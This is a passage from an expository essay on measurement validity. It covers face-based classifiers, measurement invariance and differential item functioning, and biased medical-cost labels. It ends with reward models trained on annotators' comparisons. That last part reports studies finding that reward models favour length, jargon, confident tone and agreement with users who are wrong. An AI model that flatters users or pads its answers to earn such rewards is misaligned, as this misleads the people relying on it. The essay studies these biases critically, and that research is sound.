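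Datta and colleagues asked image models to make the same artificial faces look gay or straight, and classifiers told the results apart 83% to 88% of the time. So a stereotype alone can produce accuracy as high as Wang and Kosinski's. The accuracy of Wang and Kosinski's classifier is therefore no evidence for the hormone theory, though this does not prove that the classifier relied on stereotypes. Facial expression was part of the difference between the artificial images. When Datta and colleagues kept only the more neutral faces in a small sample from OpenAI's model, accuracy fell to 72%.

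Political orientation offers a clearer test because researchers have studied it with both kinds of photograph. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski used profile pictures of more than a million people who had stated their politics. Given one liberal and one conservative, the classifier correctly told them apart in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity. But liberals and conservatives may choose different profile pictures, and Kosinski found that liberals tended to face the camera more directly.

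Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) then removed most such choices about self-presentation by photographing 591 people in a laboratory, in identical black T-shirts, with blank expressions, hair pulled back, and no jewelry or makeup. With age, gender and ethnicity controlled for, the classifier's predictions still correlated 0.22 with people's scores on a political questionnaire, and human guesses correlated 0.21. This is the defenders' best evidence, because no court, website or flattering camera angle can explain it, and the same model had some success with photographs of politicians (a correlation of 0.13).

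The result is also much weaker than the earlier one. A correlation of 0.22 means the predictions share about 5% of their variance with the questionnaire scores. If both follow bell curves, the classifier would rate a person from the more conservative half of the sample as more conservative than a person from the more liberal half about 60% of the time, compared with 69% for profile pictures. Self-presentation probably accounts for part of the drop, although the two samples also differ in other ways. Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces, but weight, diet or years of habitual expressions could all affect how a face looks in a photo, even without makeup, so the remaining correlation does not show that the facial differences are inborn.

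A comparable study of crime would take standardized photographs and ask people in confidence about the offenses they had committed. This would remove the difference in photo sources and the influence of police and courts. Some people would lie or forget, and social class could still affect both their faces and their conduct, but a correlation would be much harder to dismiss. Neither Wu and Zhang nor Hashemi and Hall had such data.

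*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue, 2025), known as the "Photo Big Five" study, shows how appearance can influence the labels a model is later used to predict, even if the model was trained on self-reports. The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kachur and colleagues (2020) trained a model on photographs and questionnaires from about 12,000 volunteers. Its predictions correlated about 0.24 on average with the volunteers' answers, enough to rank two people correctly on a trait 58% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues computed such scores from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and found that they predicted the graduates' business school rank, pay and later careers. The scores correlated only modestly with grades and test results, so they added information that those records did not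 contain.

Interviewers and managers see a graduate's face before they decide on a job or a promotion. If they prefer people who look conscientious, a score based on looks will predict pay whether or not those people are conscientious. The graduates' careers therefore cannot show that the scores measure personality, even though this looks like predictive validity because the scores were built without using pay. The evidence that they measure personality is their correlation of 0.24 with the questionnaires, and the volunteers' choice of photographs may have raised that correlation.

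## Testing whether several labels measure one trait in every group

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. In the Photo Big Five study, for instance, a wish to make a good impression could have influenced both the volunteers' photographs and their questionnaire answers. To separate such flaws from the trait, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations in one table.

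### Shared traits and shared methods

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because features of the method can influence scores for quite unrelated traits. Suppose researchers measure people's readiness for violence and their readiness to steal, using police records and a confidential questionnaire. In this invented population the two dispositions are unrelated. Each measure gets 20% of its variance from the trait, 50% from the method and 30% from random noise. In police records, the method's share might come from how heavily officers patrol a person's neighborhood. In the questionnaire, it might come from how willing a person is to admit bad behavior. The correlations are then:

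| | Violence, police | Theft, police | Violence, questionnaire | Theft, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, police | (0.70) | | | |
| Theft, police | 0.50 | (0.70) | | |
| Violence, questionnaire | 0.20 | 0 | (0.70) | |
| Theft, questionnaire | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | (0.70) |

The numbers in parentheses are the measures' reliabilities. Violence and theft correlate at 0.50 within the police records and within the questionnaires, but violence in the police records has zero correlation with theft in the questionnaire. The whole 0.50 correlation therefore comes from the method. A researcher with only one of the two sources might wrongly conclude that a general criminal disposition lies behind both violence and theft.

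Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. First, measures of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Second, these correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should be higher than those between measures of different traits by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use, which takes at least three traits to check. In the example, the same-trait correlation of 0.20 is low but above 0. It fails the third requirement because it is far below the 0.50 correlation between different traits measured by the same method.

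Many published results looked no better when Campbell and Fiske arranged them this way. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In an animal study, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. That is about as high as the correlation between repeated trials on the wheel, so the two scores were hardly distinct. Campbell and Fiske also mention the psychologist Edward Thorndike's complaint that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

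The table's usefulness depends on how independent its methods are. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Most convictions begin with an arrest, so agreement between arrests and convictions as measures of crime is closer to reliability. If two methods share some error, all the correlations between them rise together. A researcher can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the rest, but the shared error inflates their size.

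### What has to stay the same across groups

A table like this pools everyone, so a measure could meet all four requirements and still work differently for, say, men and women. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that people with the same trait level have the same distribution of indicator values whatever group they belong to. If *Y* is the indicator, *T* the trait and *G* the group, then

p(Y | T, G) = p(Y | T)

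The condition allows the groups to differ in the trait itself. A good thermometer is invariant between January and July, even though its July readings are higher. Arrests violate the condition whenever the police detect a larger share of the offenders in one group than in another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith and describes invariance as necessary for comparing measurements between populations.

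Nobody can check the equation directly, because *T* is unobservable. Researchers instead collect several indicators and fit a *factor model*, which explains the correlations among them by one underlying trait:

Y_j = v_jg + l_jg T + e_j

Here *j* stands for the indicator and *g* for the group. The *loading*, *l*, is how much the indicator rises when the trait rises by one unit. The *intercept*, *v*, is the indicator's expected value when the trait is zero, and *e* is random error.

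Bathroom scales make these terms concrete. Suppose two clinics weigh their patients, so that *T* is a patient's weight and *Y* the reading. If one scale shows pounds and the other kilograms, the loadings differ. If one scale shows 2 kg when nobody is standing on it, the intercepts differ, and if one of them is unsteady, the error variances differ. Researchers test for these differences in order, and each level of invariance permits more comparisons than the one before:

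| Level | What is the same in both groups | The clinics' scales | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which indicators reflect the trait | Both respond to weight | Which indicators belong to the trait, but no amounts |
| Equal loadings (metric) | Also *l* | Both use kilograms | Differences between people within a group, and how strongly the trait changes with other variables |
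| Equal intercepts (scalar) | Also *v* | Both show zero when empty | The groups' average trait levels |
| Equal error variances (strict) | Also the variance of *e* | Both are equally steady | The spread of the raw scores as well as their averages |

With equal loadings alone, the clinics could compare how much weight their patients lost on a diet, since a 2 kg error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another, but they could not compare average weights. Most claims about group differences are about averages, so they require the third level.

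At each level, the researcher fits the model once with the parameters free to differ between groups and once with them held equal, then checks whether the second version fits the data significantly worse. In *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)*, El-Hamamsy, Zapata-Cáceres and colleagues (2023) did this for boys and girls, using results from 2,709 children aged 7 to 11 on a 25-question test of the reasoning behind computer programming. Earlier studies had found gaps between boys' and girls' scores on such tests, but El-Hamamsy and colleagues point out that, without tests of invariance, nobody could say whether those gaps came from ability or from the questions. They concluded that their own test was fair to both boys and girls.

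### Differential item functioning

A test can also look acceptable overall when one of its questions works differently across groups. This failure of invariance in a single indicator is called *differential item functioning* (DIF), and it means that people with the same trait level give different values depending on their group. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the idea to a 1979 definition by Janice Scheuneman, under which a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Because the best available measure of ability is often the test itself, researchers usually compare people with similar total scores.

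Suppose two groups answer the same question, and researchers divide them into those with low and those with high total scores:

| Total score | Group A, correct answers | Group B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| High | 40 of 50 (80%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |

Overall, the groups did equally well. But Group A did better among the low scorers and also among the high scorers, and the totals match only because more of Group A had low scores. The *Mantel-Haenszel* method summarizes such a table as one odds ratio. In each score band *s*, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of right and wrong answers in Group A, *c* and *d* the same numbers in Group B, and *n* the total. Then

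α = Σ(a_s d_s / n_s) ÷ Σ(b_s c_s / n_s)

In the example, this gives (18 + 10) ÷ (9 + 5) = 2, so at the same total score, the odds of a correct answer are twice as high in Group A. A value of 1 would mean no DIF. El-Hamamsy and colleagues used this method and two others. Logistic regression tests whether group membership still predicts the answer after controlling for ability. Lord's chi-square compares the question's estimated difficulty and related properties between the groups.

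*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) found DIF in test questions even though their writers had followed professional fairness standards meant to prevent it. Under a threshold that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5 for right-or-wrong questions, 2.7% of the questions favored boys and 3.3% favored girls. The researchers trained language models to predict DIF from a question's wording and then looked for the words that drove the predictions. These words are useful clues because the DIF statistic doesn't show why a question favors one group. For example, a question about a football league may be easier for boys because of its subject, which is irrelevant to a reading test but might be relevant to a test of sports knowledge.

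### Medical cost as a label for health

The programs that choose US patients for extra care provide a well-documented example of DIF in an institutional label. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to one program's inputs, scores and patient outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra care, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

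Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found the reason when they compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

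On average, however, Black patients cost more than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Someone who compared only these averages might have thought the cost label was biased in Black patients' favor. The totals in the Mantel-Haenszel example conceal the DIF in a similar way.

The difference greatly affected who got help. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

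Recorded chronic conditions are an institutional label too, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. But measurements of the body support the finding. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their diabetes was more severe. Missed diagnoses would probably also hide some of the illness among Black patients, so the true gap in health could be larger than the recorded one.

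Obermeyer and colleagues recommended choosing a better label. Boeschoten and colleagues replied that another single label might also be biased, and proposed combining many imperfect ones. Using data from the Obermeyer study, they treated health as a latent trait with eight indicators: the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, measures of diabetes, anemia and kidney failure, total medical cost, and the cost of avoidable care. Their model used a patient's earlier records and race to predict latent health. To calculate the scores, they entered the same race for everyone, so that patients with the same records would get the same score.

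The published version, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, reports how many fewer chronic conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score:

| Score | Gap in chronic conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.963 | 0.864 to 1.063 |
| Predicted cost, adjusted for race | 0.577 | 0.478 to 0.677 |
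| Predicted latent health | 0.051 | −0.012 to 0.113 |

Adjusting the cost score for race still left 60% of the gap, while modeling latent health removed nearly all of it. The improvement is real, but chronic conditions were one of the eight indicators that defined latent health. A comparison on a measure of illness that the model had not used would have been a harder test.

Boeschoten and colleagues then tested medical cost for differential item functioning (DIF) by letting its intercept differ by race, which significantly improved the model's fit. They estimated the DIF at 0.198, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.225. Since the model uses the logarithm of cost, white patients' costs were e^0.198 − 1 = 21.9% higher than those of Black patients with the same modeled health. Allowing for this difference did not make the predictions fairer, because cost was only one of eight indicators and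 its bias had a limited effect on the combined score.

They also estimated DIF for the other indicators, and here a reader should be careful. In the text, a positive number for cost means that white patients had the higher value. In the caption of the table that lists all eight estimates, the numbers stand for Black patients' deviation from white patients, which would reverse the finding. Both versions of the paper contain this conflict. The text is probably right about cost, because it agrees with the comparison at equal illness by Obermeyer and colleagues. The overall averages in their study can be set beside some of the other estimates:

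| Indicator | DIF estimate | White patients' average | Black patients' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 0.453 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Diabetes severity (HbA1c) | −0.343 | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Blood pressure (systolic average) | −0.262 | 126.6 | 130.3 |
| Anemia (hematocrit) | 0.250 | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Kidney failure (creatinine) | −0.019 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

If the estimates are white minus Black, as in the text, four of the five have the same sign as the difference in averages, and the one for chronic conditions does not. DIF compares patients with equal health and the averages do not, so the four matches are weak evidence for the text's reading and the mismatch does not contradict it. The sign for chronic conditions matters because Obermeyer and colleagues preferred that label to cost. On the text's reading, white patients have more recorded conditions than equally healthy Black patients,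 so the label, like cost, would understate Black patients' needs. On the caption's reading, it would overstate them. Anyone who wants to use these estimates should first check how the model codes race in the code that Boeschoten and colleagues archived as *vankesteren/fair_measurement v1.0* (2020).

A more serious problem is that Boeschoten and colleagues seem to have tested one indicator at a time, assuming each time that the other seven worked the same way in both groups. All eight intervals exclude zero, so the results together contradict that assumption.

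### A bias that the data cannot reveal

This difficulty comes from the factor model itself, so changing the software or sample cannot remove it. Suppose the loadings and error variances are equal in Groups A and B, and the trait averages zero in Group A. Let *U* be a quantity that has the same distribution in Group B as the trait has in Group A. Two explanations could then account for higher indicator values in Group B.

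- **A real difference.** The intercepts are equal, but everyone in Group B has *d* more of the trait, so T = U + d. Each indicator is then Y_j = v_j + l_j(U + d) + e_j.
- **Biased indicators.** The trait has the same distribution in both groups, so T = U, but each indicator's intercept is higher in Group B by *d* times its loading. Each indicator is then Y_j = (v_j + l_j d) + l_j U + e_j.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same result in both cases:

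Y_j = v_j + l_j d + l_j U + e_j

This is true of every indicator at once, so the two explanations predict the same value of every statistic, including averages and correlations. Adding a million people, or ten indicators with the same kind of bias, would not distinguish them. The data are equally consistent with a mixture of the two, in which the real difference is *d* − *c* and the bias in each indicator is *c* times its loading, for any number *c*.

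The test for equal intercepts therefore cannot detect this bias. A model with equal intercepts will fit indicators with this bias perfectly, and the researcher will report invariance and a real group difference of *d*. The test finds only indicators whose bias differs from that of the others. The Mantel-Haenszel method has the same limit, because people's total scores contain the bias that all the questions share.

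The proof requires each label's bias to be proportional to its loading, which happens easily when the bias enters early. Suppose arrests, charges and convictions all depend on how much contact someone has with the police, and people in Group B have more contact for the same conduct. The extra contact raises each record by as much as it would if it came from extra crime. The records are still consistent with one another, but together they measure police contact.

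To get any further, researchers need an *anchor item*, an indicator that they assume works alike in all groups. The gap between the groups on the anchor, divided by its loading, gives the real difference in the trait. Whatever remains of the gaps on the other indicators is DIF. Everything then depends on the choice of anchor, as in this invented case:

| Indicator | Loading | Gap, Group B minus Group A | DIF if self-reports are the anchor | DIF if arrests are the anchor |
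|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Convictions | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Self-reported offenses | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Real difference in the trait | | | 0 | 0.60 |

If self-reports are the anchor, the groups offend equally and the police and courts treat Group B more harshly. If arrests are the anchor, Group B offends more and its members conceal it when asked. Both accounts fit the data exactly. Trusting the majority of indicators doesn't settle the question, because the two that point to more offending in Group B, arrests and convictions, share a method. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, and including charges and prison terms would enlarge the majority without making it more reliable. The justification for an anchor has to come from outside the data. For self-reports, it might be a study that checked people's answers against an independent record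 in both groups.

A single yes-or-no label such as "convicted" is not enough to test invariance. Suppose 6% of one group and 3% of another have convictions. If the trait is defined as whatever convicted people have and others lack, then everyone with the trait has the label and no one else does, so invariance holds perfectly. But suppose instead that 20% of each group has the trait, and that courts convict 30% of those people in the first group, 15% in the second, and no one without the trait. Then invariance fails badly, yet the conviction rates are the same as before. Adding features such as age or a photograph does not help, because both explanations remain possible for people of each age or with each kind of face. Developers of a classifier who have only conviction labels therefore cannot show that convictions mean the same thing in every group, and critics cannot use those labels to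 show that they don't.

### Fair measurement and equal prediction

Developers more often check for *predictive invariance*, which means that people with the same score have the same expected outcome whatever their group. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that when groups differ in the trait, a test that measures the trait in the same way in each group will generally not meet this condition.

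A simple case shows why. Let a test score be X = T + e and a later outcome be Y = T + u, where *e* and *u* are independent errors that behave alike in both groups. Both measures are therefore invariant. Let *r* be the reliability of the score, the share of its variance within a group that comes from the trait, and let μ_g be the average trait level in group *g*. If everything follows bell curves, the best prediction of the outcome is

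E(Y | X, g) = rX + (1 − r)μ_g

The last term depends on the group. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and the groups average 100 and 90. For someone with a score of 95, the best prediction is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 100 = 96 in the first group and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94 in the second. The predictions differ because a score of 95 is below the first group's average, where it more likely reflects bad luck, and above the second group's, where it more likely reflects good luck. They are the same only if the test has no error (*r* = 1) or the groups have the same average.

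This could also explain why the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. A formula that ignores group membership slightly overpredicts outcomes for the group with the lower average, even if the test and the grades are both unbiased. The overprediction therefore doesn't prove that the test favors Black students, but it doesn't rule out bias either.

Richard Darlington had found a similar conflict in 1971, as Hutchinson and Mitchell describe. He wrote the competing standards of test fairness as correlations between group membership, test score and outcome. If group and outcome correlate 0.2, and score and outcome correlate 0.5, then equal prediction requires a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 between group and score. The opposite standard, that group should be unrelated to score among people with the same outcome, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The two standards agree only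 if the score predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ in the outcome. Darlington's second standard compares people with the same observed outcome, whereas Millsap's compares people with the same trait. These comparisons can give different answers when the outcome is an institutional label.

A developer who adjusts a score until it predicts rearrest equally well in two groups may be making it a worse measure of conduct. If the groups really differ in the trait, equally good prediction is a reason to suspect that the score measures the trait differently in each.

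### Recent uses in machine learning

In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning. As a possible counterpart, they suggested comparing the groups' values on each input feature among people with the same model score. Researchers have since adapted the older tests more directly, sometimes treating the model as the instrument that measures people or their writing, and sometimes giving the test to the models themselves.

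Automated essay scoring is the closest case to ordinary testing. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends running a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis on human graders' scores, repeating it on the model's scores and comparing the results. If a question disadvantages a group only in the model's scores, the model has introduced the problem. If it does so in both sets, the cause may be the question or human judgments that the model has learned to copy. The comparison therefore can't show that the human scores are unbiased. It is also difficult to use with small groups, because a few dozen essays are rarely enough for a reliable estimate.

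*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses invariance testing to search for groups in which a model makes unusual errors, without the groups being named beforehand. One version of the method sorts people by a variable such as age, subtracts the average error from each person's error, and keeps a running total from youngest to oldest. If age makes no difference, the total stays close to zero. If the model scores older people too low, the total drifts away, and the method splits the sample where it is farthest from zero. A second test looks for changes in how widely the errors vary. An essay-scoring model might mark all non-native speakers down by one point, or it might grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Debelak counts both as unfair. The first corresponds roughly to unequal intercepts in the factor model, and the second to unequal error variances. But the method measures errors against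 the recorded labels, so if human graders also marked non-native speakers down by one point, a model that copied them would pass.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the Mantel-Haenszel method to groups of models, using HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The researchers sort models into three bands by overall performance and check whether one group passes a particular item more often than another group in the same band. With many items, some will show large differences by chance, so the researchers simulate results without any DIF and record the largest difference in each simulation. They set their strictest cutoff at the value that only 5% of these largest differences exceed. Because the bands are based on HarmBench results, the method again looks for items that are out of line with the rest. It could miss a difference that affects the entire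 benchmark, perhaps because one group's developers had trained on similar requests.

Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models personality questionnaires designed for people and interpreting the results as personality. Some studies report that a model's average scores are close to human ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages on the Big Five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Such questionnaires reverse some of their statements, so that agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other, and its average of 3 falls within that range. Comparing loadings would reveal the difference, because people's answers to the two kinds of statement move in opposite directions. Sühr and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish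 invariance between people and models before they compare scores. This is reasonable, but comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests whether language models apply one standard of hate speech to every target by changing only the group that a sentence mentions, an experiment that is seldom possible with people. If the label changes, the researchers also compare the model's reasons for the two decisions to see whether its stated criteria have changed. The test doesn't need an anchor item, because the researchers fix the content themselves instead of inferring it from other indicators. However, the swap must not change how hateful the sentence is. Some definitions of hate speech take account of a group's history of persecution, so the same words can be more hateful about one group than about another, and a change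 in the label could be correct.

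## What reward models learn from annotators' comparisons

Changing one feature of a text and holding the rest fixed is also the best way to find out what a reward model has learned. For example, a researcher can make an answer longer without adding information, then check whether the model's score rises and whether people prefer the longer version. Knowing how developers collect the annotators' choices that train the model helps in interpreting the results.

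### How a comparison becomes a label

Developers take some prompts from logs of real conversations and get others from the annotators themselves. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India talked to a model about something related to their values and compared its answers. They were told to follow their own opinions. More often, annotators apply written guidelines. Those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) asked people judging computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles. Developers use the term "preference data" both for choices that record what one person likes and for choices that record how one person applied somebody else's rules.

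Annotators' working conditions also differ. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional annotators with bachelor's degrees. Each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look up facts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) paid 300 crowd workers $3 each for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

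De Langis and colleagues recorded what annotators read before choosing between two answers by blurring all the text except the words under the mouse cursor. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. In about half of the trials, they reread something, most often the answer they went on to choose. Annotators agreed less on pairs that took them longer to read. They also skipped the later parts of answers disproportionately often, so they may miss a mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer, although they can see at a glance that the answer is long. Blurring makes reading more laborious, so annotators may skip less in an ordinary interface.

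Developers then filter the choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five judgments of each pair and kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five annotators rate how much better the second answer is, on a scale from −3 to 3, and their ratings are −2, −2, 1, 1 and 2. The filter keeps 1, 1 and 2, which looks like a consensus even though two of the five clearly preferred the first answer. Agreement among the remaining ratings is no evidence of reliability, because the filter selected for it.

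For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded a pair if they could not tell which answer was better. But a reward model trained on the remaining pairs must still score answers to controversial questions. This resembles the bail problem, where a model trained on released defendants has to predict what detained defendants would have done if released.

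### From choices to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If *r*(a) and *r*(b) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that an annotator chooses *a* over *b* is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73.1%, and a lead of 2 gives 88.1%.

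To fit the reward, developers usually take a language model, make it output a single number instead of text, and adjust it to reduce the total of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all training pairs. If the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the pair adds 0.31 to the total. If it is 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order lead to larger adjustments. With enough data, the fitted rewards reproduce how often annotators choose each answer. If 73.1% of annotators choose *a*, the best fit makes *a*'s reward 1 higher than the other answer's.

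Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect how well the model fits annotators' choices. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and comparisons within prompts can't establish that an answer scoring 2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another.

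The formula also has no way of telling why people chose as they did. Suppose annotators' choices depend on an answer's quality plus 0.3 for every extra 100 words. If two answers are equally good and one is 200 words longer, the longer one leads by 0.6 and wins 64.6% of the time. The best-fitting reward is then quality plus 0.003 per word. A developer who tests this reward on held-out comparisons will find that it beats a reward that measures quality alone:

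| Pair of answers | How often annotators choose the longer one | Accuracy of a reward that includes length | Accuracy of a reward for quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, one 200 words longer | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50% |
| The longer one has 200 more words but is worse by 0.4 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |

In the second row, the reward for quality alone always identifies the better answer and does worse than guessing.

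Adding surface features to a model on purpose may have a similar effect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. With the text alone, all scored below an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. When they added each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. Toxicity and refusals may well be part of what people care about in an answer, but the AUC would also rise if the extra features only helped the models predict annotators' shortcuts.

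### Experiments on length, lists, tone and agreement

Three studies from 2023 identified the main features other than quality that reward models may learn from annotators' comparisons. Singhal and colleagues showed that training a chatbot on a reward for length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from a full reward model. Sharma and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Telling users what they want to hear is known as *sycophancy*. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

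Developers have since tried to remove the effect of length, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The length of the correct answer should not affect how often it beats the wrong one. The oldest model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

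Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added the user's own suggested answer to the prompt. They then checked how often the model gave its highest score to the answer the user had suggested:

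| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The first column should be zero because each model had picked the right answer when the user made no suggestion. DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The AllenAI model did best when the user was right and nearly worst when the user was wrong, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have ranked it first.

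These experiments use questions with known answers, so errors are easy to identify. For open questions, researchers have to ask people to judge the answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

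The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but that ratio leaves out the difference in sign, which matters more.

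With lists, by contrast, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. They disagreed on only about 13% to 15% of the pairs, but they would have disagreed on only 19% if each had picked the list at random 89.5% of the time. With flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did and disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. The overall rates were similar, but the models and people often preferred flattery in different answers.

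Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these patterns in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the models. When only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models strongly preferred jargon, although the training data favored it only slightly. People did not share this preference when they compared answers that differed only in jargon.

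These are failures of discriminant validity. Length and jargon are distinct from preference. A program can measure length without understanding the answer, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does so by counting characters. A measure of preference may correlate with length, but only as much as people's preferences do. By that standard, high scores for jargon are a clear failure, but high scores for lists are not. The newer models' penalty for long correct answers is also a failure, in the opposite direction.

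### Whether people really want longer or warmer answers

Annotators' comparisons cannot show whether length, warmth and confidence are part of what people want, because annotators who enjoy long answers and annotators who mistake length for thoroughness will choose the same way. A defender of reward models could argue that these qualities are part of what people want, since long answers often contain more information and someone who has had bad news may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a blunt one. If so, the 0.3 per 100 words in the example is a preference, and removing it would make the reward a worse measure.

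Better evidence would come from having annotators compare two answers, check the facts in both, and then compare them again. Projects such as *Cheems*, whose annotators may already look things up, could do this with little extra work by also recording a choice before the checking. Suppose people at first choose the longer of two equally good answers 64.6% of the time. If this falls to 50% after checking, they had mistaken length for quality. If it stays at 64.6%, either they want longer answers or checking facts did not correct the mistake.

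Asking people to choose between answers after using them would help distinguish these two possibilities. Someone who asked for a recipe could choose after cooking from both answers, and a programmer could choose after running the code from both. The cook may no longer prefer the longer recipe after searching through 600 words for the oven temperature.

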